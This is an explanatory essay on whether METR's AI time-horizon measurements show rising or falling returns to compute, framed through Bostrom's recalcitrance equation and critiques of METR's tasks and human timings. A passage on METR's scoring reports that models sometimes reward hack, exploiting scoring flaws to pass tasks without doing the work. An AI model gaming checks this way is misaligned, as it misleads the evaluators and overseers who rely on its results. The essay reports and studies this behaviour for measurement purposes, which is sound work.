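# AI Task-Completion Time Horizons as a Measure of Returns to Compute

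## Recalcitrance, compute and time horizons

The returns to compute are the gains in capability that AI developers get from using more computing power. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on whether those returns are steady, shrinking or growing. If they shrink, progress will slow once developers can no longer multiply their spending, whereas growing returns could speed up progress even on a flat budget. Developers' use of computing power has grown exponentially for years. So has the length of task that AI systems can complete, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures in human working time. Comparing these trends is one way to estimate the returns, but it takes some care because any trend over time reflects both the effort people put in and the difficulty of the work.

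### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated effort from difficulty in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted to know how long a machine of about human ability would take to become far more able than any human, and his model fits on one line:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, changes. O is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how skilled that effort is. R is recalcitrance, the amount of that effort needed for one unit of improvement. Suppose a team puts in 60 units of effort a year and each extra point of intelligence takes 6 units. The system then gains 10 points a year. If the team doubles its effort to 120 units, the gain rises to 20 points. But if each point now takes 12 units, the gain is still 10, and an observer who saw only the scores would report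 steady progress without noticing that each point takes twice as much effort as before.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to vary widely with the method of improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he thought that raising human intelligence through better diet and public health would bring steeply diminishing returns, while genetic enhancement would become easier at first and harder later. He thought recalcitrance might be low for AI, partly because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. He also expected optimization power to rise as machines neared human level, first through new investment and then through the machines' own work. He concluded that the transition to superintelligence would probably take years or less, though he did not rule out decades.

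That forecast depends on recalcitrance staying low. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected that researchers may find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer and longer for the next ones. Recalcitrance would then rise with intelligence, and there may be no explosion. He also claimed that Bostrom never mentions this possibility, but that claim seems too strong. The reading-group guide lists diminishing returns for several methods, and *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's defence of Bostrom's book, quotes his remark that recalcitrance could not stay constant near the physical limits of information processing.

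Benthall's other complaint, that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, is harder to answer. The equation gives the speed at which intelligence changes, so it needs a unit of intelligence. MIRI replies that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only" and treated one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. This is a fair defence of the book, but it does little to help anyone find out whether recalcitrance is rising.

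The choice of unit can also change the conclusion about recalcitrance. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate in Elo points. Their ratings have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured in strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. From the same games, someone who held effort constant would therefore find constant recalcitrance using Elo and falling recalcitrance using strength.

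### Compute as a measure of effort

The effort side of the equation also needs a unit, and compute is the part of the effort that is easiest to count. Compute is a quantity of calculation, and its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about

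$$6 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is training compute, the compute used to produce one model. Developers also use experimental compute for research runs to find better methods. Inference compute is what a finished model uses to work on a task. It comes to about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, since the model no longer has to adjust its parameters. A model that reasons for ten times as long before answering, measured in tokens, uses roughly ten times the inference compute, with no change in its training compute.

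Better methods can substitute for more compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much compute a new method saves at equal performance. The Chinchilla study of 2022 is a well-documented example. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any increase in training compute on larger models and little on more text. The Chinchilla results favoured much more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three versions of the studied models' parameter counts differed by as much as 15.2%, but that the choice of version hardly changed the recommended ratio.

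*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated how much compute the switch to the Chinchilla advice saved. It worked out the best performance attainable with a fixed compute budget under the older advice, then calculated how much compute would be needed to match it under the Chinchilla advice. The saving was 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and 4-fold for models the size of PaLM, a far larger Google model.

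Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as a chosen baseline counts as 4 × 10²⁴. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 each year. A single multiplier is a simplification. In the Chinchilla case, the same change of method helped a large model more than twice as much as a small one, so part of the gain attributed to better methods may depend on having more compute.

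Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort because it leaves out the people who design the experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experimental compute, not research labour, limits the pace of algorithmic progress, and they acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. If recalcitrance is measured as the additional compute needed for one more unit of capability, AI will look easier to improve than it is if researchers have become more numerous or more skilful over the same period.

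### Doubling times

Studies of these trends usually report a doubling time, the time that an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is d days, the quantity grows each year by a factor of

$$2^{365/d}.$$

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives METR's headline estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 207 days. That is growth of about 3.4-fold a year (2 to the power of 365/207, or about 1.76). The 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to a proportionally wider range of yearly growth, from 4.6-fold down to 2.9-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly multiple, so a doubling every 103.5 days would mean growth of about 11.5-fold a year.

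A yearly growth factor can also be converted into a doubling time. A 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithmic progress equals 1.81 doublings a year, or one every 202 days. When two quantities are multiplied, their doublings per year add. If training compute also grew fourfold a year (two doublings), effective compute would double 3.81 times a year, growing 14-fold.

### Two readings of the same years

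A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR's statistical fit predicts the model will complete successfully 50% of the time, unless another rate is stated. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. The time horizon could serve as the unit that Bostrom left out, because it puts weak and strong models on one scale and measures them in hours of human work, which are meaningful outside any particular test.

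The older way to track returns to compute uses a model's prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For training compute C, spent on a well-chosen mix of model size and data,

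$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

The relation held across eight orders of magnitude. Researchers call such relations neural scaling laws, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents power laws of this form for compute, data and model size.

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, multiplying it by 10 to the power of −0.05, or 0.89. The next table applies the law to an invented starting loss of 4.

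| Training compute (start = 1) | Loss | Extra compute per 0.1 of loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | – |
| 10 | 3.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 260 |

If we measure progress by loss, the right-hand column is recalcitrance, and it rises about elevenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and called it a pretty bad scaling relationship.

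The full picture is probably a little worse, because loss cannot fall to zero on partly unpredictable text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law with a floor, so that only the loss above that floor shrinks as a power of compute. It also treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental regimes, so the million-fold figure applies to the conditions that Kaplan and colleagues studied and may not hold exactly under others.

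Few people who used the models over these years would have guessed any of this. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* grants that scaling clearly worked, and that the step up from GPT-2 visibly improved the quality of the text as well as the technical metric. It then discusses a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model, in which accuracy in a mathematics competition rises in a neat line as compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute, which again indicates diminishing returns.

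Time horizons give the opposite impression. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 at 2 seconds and OpenAI's 2025 model o3 at 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300 or between eleven and twelve doublings. Early doublings added a few seconds of human work, while the last added most of an hour in about the same number of months. AI systems therefore seem to become easier to improve as they get better. But compute was also multiplying, so whether each added minute took less effort depends on how fast compute grew relative to the time horizon.

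The two sets of measurements do not have to contradict each other. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a model that works through a task in steps and gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of steps H that it can complete without error half of the time satisfies p^H = 0.5, which gives

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. At 99.5% it is about 138, and at 99.75% about 277. The first doubling requires a gain of half a percentage point, and the second a quarter of a point. So accuracy can rise by smaller and smaller amounts while the length of task a model completes grows exponentially.

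The derivation simplifies by assuming that a model never recovers from a mistake, and recovery seems to be part of what has improved. In samples of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. The derivation still shows that diminishing returns on one scale can coexist with exponential growth on another, so citing only one of the two curves cannot settle the matter.

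Loss is close to what training directly improves, and its relation to compute is unusually regular. But hardly anyone wants a lower loss for its own sake, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* suggests that the length of task a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value. Measured by loss, AI has become steadily harder to improve, though exponential growth in compute has hidden this. It may have become no harder to improve, or even easier, if progress is measured by task length instead.

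## How METR measures time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR collects tasks, finds out how long they take skilled people, and runs each model on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures and reads the horizon off that curve. A choice at any of these steps can change the result.

### Tasks and human timings

The original study, published by Kwa and colleagues in March 2025, used 170 tasks. The HCAST suite contributed 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven difficult problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. The other 66 tasks were new, and each was a single step in a software developer's work that takes one to 30 seconds. METR needed these short tasks to place models from before 2023 on the scale.

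In one three-second task, the model picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a short program of system commands. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, the model writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping every function working. Software scores all the tasks, so METR can only include work whose outcome a program can check.

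To find out how long the tasks take humans, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, called baseliners. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the models. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by baseliners, totaling 2,529 hours.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One slow attempt affects this mean less than it would affect an ordinary average. If three people finish in 30, 40 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 83. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and baseliners succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers'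 estimates instead.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR next connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. The model works on the task until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Kwa and colleagues ran each model on each task about eight times, and METR now does six runs.

METR scores every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a success threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, a model has to match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. To reduce the influence of large families of similar tasks, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

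The curve relates the probability of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitting procedure produces two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The second, β, measures how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts the same number of tasks at each of five lengths, with the invented success rates in the second column below. The best-fitting curve has h = 64 minutes and β = 1.

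| Human time for the task | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 42% | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 23% | 20% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 6% | 6% |

The model's time horizon is 64 minutes, even though it succeeded in only 42% of its attempts at 64-minute tasks, because the curve is fitted to tasks of every length. This makes good use of limited data, but it assumes that tasks become regularly harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans take increases. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that it failed for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

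The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

$$t_p = h \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% success, the example model's horizon is 64 × (0.2/0.8), or 16 minutes. This fourfold drop from the 50% horizon is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although the two grew at almost the same rate. For 99% success, the example gives about 39 seconds. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says METR does not report such figures because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the answer.

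METR estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeating the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The resulting error bars for individual models are wide, but the errors are highly correlated across models because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

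### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long an agent (a model working through a scaffold) can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go.

Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

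The time horizon does not measure how many jobs AI can displace either. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The newspaper article *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) reports that enthusiasts nonetheless cite METR's chart to claim that AI could replace whole departments, and that company executives have changed strategy in that belief.

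A task's length is the time it would take a person new to the work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An employee who already knows the project may need far less time.

### New tasks, a correction and a ceiling

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the runs from its own software to Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

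The revision changed the horizons of individual models considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most estimates stayed within their earlier confidence intervals, but the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

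The larger suite relies more on estimates for its long tasks. Baseliners had timed six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite, but only five of the 31 in the new one. Across tasks of all lengths, about 29% of the times are expert estimates rather than usable timings. The estimates for the longest tasks affect the measured growth rate because only recent models can complete those tasks. If experts overestimated their length by a factor of two and judged the shorter tasks correctly, the newest models' measured time horizons would be inflated by up to one doubling.

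The software around the model had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with METR's own framework than with Inspect, probably because they were sensitive to differences in the scaffold. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes with METR's framework and 78 minutes with Inspect. On the new suite, METR found only minor differences between the frameworks for the three models it tested with both.

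On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when a program fits a curve. Such a penalty tends to flatten the curve, and for a model that succeeds at most tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures above predate the correction.

By then the suite was also running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the data could not show whether the apparent acceleration during those months was real.

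The curve explains much of this noise. With the same steepness as in the worked example (β = 1), a model that succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 64 hours. At 90% success the horizon would be 144 hours, and at 95% it would be 304. With 31 tasks of that length and six runs on each, the difference between 90% and 95% is only about nine successful runs. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

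Cheating can change the result even more. Models sometimes reward hack, which means they exploit a flaw in the scoring to pass a task without doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Human reviewers then examine those runs and decide whether to change the score.

In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating runs were scored. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and over 270 hours, far above the 16-hour limit, if they counted as successes. Neither treatment is clearly right. Scoring a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly, but the run provides no evidence that it could. METR did not regard these figures as robust, and it seems wrong to treat either as a point on the growth curve.

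### Objections to the tasks and the timings

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the publication Transformer, rejects the measurements much more broadly. He argues that no meaningful conclusions can be drawn from them because the tasks are unrealistic and the human timings are poor.

METR had itself listed many ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other agents, seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and mostly have environments that change only when the model acts. Single mistakes are rarely penalized. METR also scored the tasks of a minute or more on 16 such factors, which it calls "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. He argues that this could have been the main result.

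Kwa and colleagues agree that models do worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for length. But they found that performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it only covers the range of messiness in METR's own suite, where software scores every task. METR reports that in later work, agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

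Witkin also worries about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could check 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the study, and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers would make a model's measured horizon too long, and would also make the growth rate too high if newer models had memorised more.

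Witkin's most serious objections concern the baseliners. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and collected only about three successful timings per task. Because only the fastest person on a task received the speed bonus, he argues, most would have earned more by working slowly. METR's own review of 50 recordings supports his suspicion that the times are too long. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

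In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same problems. Witkin concludes that a five-hour horizon might mean only one hour of work for a suitable expert.

METR did not comment to Transformer before the essay appeared, but its published documentation addresses part of the criticism. METR writes there that its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because baseliners lack the context that professionals have in their daily work. In the experiment on METR's code, the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. So the scale seems usable if we read it as hours of work by a competent newcomer. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace its experienced engineers would need a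 different measurement.

For the returns to compute, errors in the horizon's growth rate matter more than errors in its level. If experts would take one fifth of the recorded time on every task, every horizon would shrink to a fifth, but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin responds that the error may vary with task length. Experts may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. If expert time grew only as recorded time to the power of 0.8, each doubling of the recorded horizon would be 0.8 of a doubling in expert time, and METR's original doubling time would rise from 207 days to 259.

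There is some evidence that the choice of timings can have an effect like this. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, whose time estimates assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The resulting doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier problems in particular, which would stretch the lower end of the scale and make progress look faster. Witkin also expects an error that makes progress look faster, but one caused by times that are too long for hard tasks.

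Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with uncertainty in those times included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

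ErnestScribbler also found a bias in the other direction. METR discards failed human attempts, so a task that most people fail can look short because the few who solved it were quick. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Some of the known errors therefore make models look worse than they are, though this one does not cancel out the slowness of the baseliners.

The post is one person's work, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so a replication would be useful. It also leaves out a bias similar to the one in Witkin's argument. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the growth rate could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. For now, the growth rate looks considerably more secure than the level of any horizon, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

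### The update of November 2026

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. It presents evaluations of public models that bear on whether AI could speed up AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, which extends the range of the time-horizon chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. A working week is about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours at which METR had called its previous suite unreliable. The length of task that leading models can complete has kept doubling, roughly every 3.6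 months. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, however, so the top of the new scale is open to the same kind of error as January's long tasks.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, which partly addresses the complaint about realism. One reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show.

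Results on such work were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to score them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

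Models still improved on the design task. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to want to use. Either way, the ratings rose within a year, so the poor results do not show that judgment is beyond the reach of current methods.

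Other tests of real work also produced lower results than the time-horizon chart might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can handle, and that the overestimate is growing.

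Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret this gap. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The exponential growth in METR's chart was therefore measured on work that software can check, and no comparable series yet exists for work that depends on judgment.

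## What exponential growth in time horizons implies about recalcitrance

Rearranging Bostrom's equation gives recalcitrance:

$$R = \frac{O}{dI/dt}$$

To use this on AI, we have to decide what to count as effort and what to count as intelligence. The simplest choice is to count the compute that developers use in a year as effort and the time horizon, in hours, as intelligence. Suppose compute multiplies by G each year and the horizon by H. The yearly gain in hours is proportional to the horizon, so it also multiplies by H. Recalcitrance is then the compute needed for one more hour of time horizon, and each year it multiplies by

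$$\frac{G}{H}.$$

It rises if compute grows faster than the horizon, stays constant if the two grow equally fast, and falls if the horizon grows faster.

In an invented example, compute grows fourfold a year (G = 4) from one unit in the first year, and the horizon starts at one hour. If the horizon triples each year (H = 3), it reaches 3, 9 and then 27 hours, so the yearly gains are 2, 6 and 18 hours. Developers use 1, 4 and 16 units of compute in those years. An additional hour therefore takes 0.50 units in the first year, 0.67 in the second and 0.89 in the third.

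If H is 4, the gains are 3, 12 and 48 hours, and an additional hour takes a third of a unit of compute in all three years. If H is 10, the gains are 9, 90 and 900 hours, and the compute per additional hour drops from 0.11 units to 0.04 and then 0.02. After ten years, an additional hour would take about 18 times as much compute as at the start if H were 3, and about a ten-thousandth as much if H were 10.

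With G = 4, the dividing line is a time horizon that doubles every six months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, 207 days, is slightly longer, but its confidence interval includes both shorter and longer doubling times than six months. Whitfill and colleagues also remark that OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If the two rates are that close, a modest error in either could reverse the conclusion.

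### Counting in doublings

A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 6* raises the possibility that doubling a computer's speed makes it more intelligent by a fixed amount, rather than twice as intelligent, just as doubling the speed might let weather forecasters predict a fixed number of days further ahead. This view corresponds to measuring intelligence by the logarithm of the time horizon, so that going from one minute to two is as much progress as going from one week to two.

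On this scale, exponential growth in the horizon is steady progress of log₂ H doublings a year. Compute multiplies by G each year while the yearly gain stays the same, so recalcitrance also multiplies by G. In the example it rises fourfold a year whether H is 3, 4 or 10. A higher H means that each doubling takes less compute at any given time, but that amount still rises. For recalcitrance to stay constant on this scale in the example, the horizon would have to double once in the first year, four times in the second and sixteen times in the third. That growth would be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

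We could also measure a year's effort by the number of times compute doubled, which is two if G is 4. Dividing this by the number of times the horizon doubled gives log G / log H, which does not change from year to year.

| Yearly growth of the horizon (G = 4) | Compute per additional hour | Compute per doubling of the horizon | Compute doublings per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3 | rises 1.33-fold a year | rises 4-fold a year | constant at 1.26 |
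| H = 4 | constant | rises 4-fold a year | constant at 1.00 |
| H = 10 | falls to 0.4 of its value each year | rises 4-fold a year | constant at 0.60 |

The last column departs somewhat from Bostrom's definition. He divided effort itself by improvement, whereas the column measures effort in doublings of compute, and each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the one before. The ratio could therefore stay constant while a developer's compute bill quadrupled every year (at unchanged prices).

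People disagreed about units in similar ways before time horizons were introduced. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) collected historical cases that might show how much improvement people get for additional effort. In one case, the chip maker Intel invested exponentially more money and research time in its processors, and their speed also grew exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than the investment. This resembles the bottom row of the table. Measured in operations per second, chips became easier to improve, but each doubling of speed still took more investment than the last.

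World economic output is closer to the middle row, since exponentially growing investment has produced roughly proportional growth in output. In computer chess, when the computing power given to an unchanged program grows exponentially, the number of moves ahead it can search grows only linearly, and its Elo rating seems to rise linearly too. If we measure intelligence by Elo, recalcitrance rises as fast as compute.

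Converting Elo into playing strength, as in Forethought's example, could change that last conclusion. A 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in strength. If doubling compute added 120 points, it would also double the program's strength, so the compute per unit of strength would stay constant. If it added only 60 points, strength would rise by about 41%, and recalcitrance would rise on both the Elo and strength scales.

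Yudkowsky concluded that we should not expect one law to cover all these cases. He suggested that people who disagree about AI progress should each write down a function relating investment to output and say how it fits past observations. He expected them to define investment and output differently. He also thought his own definition of intelligence fit most historical data poorly, and that observable quantities might work better. Time horizons fit that advice well, although measuring them in hours does not mean that each additional hour represents an equal gain in capability.

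### From two trends to a power law

So far compute and the horizon have both been functions of time. If we eliminate time, we get a direct relation between them:

$$Y = kC^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\log H}{\log G}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is compute, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute, so 1% more compute goes with a horizon about γ% longer. With G = 4, γ is 0.79 if H is 3, 1 if H is 4, and 1.66 if H is 10.

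Each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by 2^γ. For the three cases that is a factor of 1.73, 2 or 3.16, and it is the same for the first doubling as for the twentieth. The gain from one more FLOP behaves differently:

$$\frac{dY}{dC} = \gamma k C^{\gamma-1}$$

This gain shrinks as compute grows if γ is below 1 and increases if γ is above 1. When compute quadruples, the gain per additional FLOP falls to 0.75 times its previous value in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises to 2.5 times its previous value in the third. These factors are the reciprocals of the changes in compute per additional hour in the table.

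A γ slightly below 1 means diminishing returns to compute, though it can look like increasing returns because each doubling of compute adds more time to the horizon than the last. With γ at 0.79 and a horizon of one hour, doubling compute adds about 44 minutes, and doubling it again adds about 76. But the second doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the first, so each FLOP adds less time.

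The exponent can also be read as describing how recalcitrance depends on the level already reached. Benthall considers a system whose recalcitrance rises linearly with its intelligence. The system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, and outside researchers add a constant amount of effort. He shows that intelligence then approaches linear growth, so there is no intelligence explosion.

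That result depends on the outside effort staying constant. Suppose instead that all the effort comes from outside and grows exponentially, as compute has, while recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \frac{G^{t}}{I} \quad\Rightarrow\quad I^2 \propto G^{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \propto G^{t/2}$$

(The middle step ignores the starting value, which soon stops mattering.) Intelligence grows exponentially, and γ is one half. If compute quadrupled every year, intelligence and recalcitrance would both double every year. So the rising recalcitrance that Benthall offers as an obstacle to explosive growth is compatible with an exponential trend, as long as developers keep multiplying the effort.

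Constant recalcitrance does not guarantee that exponential growth continues. Suppose the horizon grew fourfold in a year to 10 hours, and compute grew equally fast. That year's compute raised the horizon by 7.5 hours. If developers use only the same amount of compute in each following year, Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance gives a horizon of 17.5 hours after one year and 25 hours after two.

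If C is the size of one training run, the power law predicts that a second run of the same size with the same methods would leave the horizon at 10 hours. The two models give different predictions for a flat budget, even though they fit the earlier exponential growth equally well.

### The attribution problem

Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will form a power law when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the world's output of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years. If the time horizon doubles twice a year, it doubles 54 times in that period, which makes it proportional to the number of papers raised to the 54th power. Nobody would conclude that publishing more papers has anything like that effect. Compute does help to improve AI, but an exponent calculated this way also includes the effects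 of anything else that grew alongside compute.

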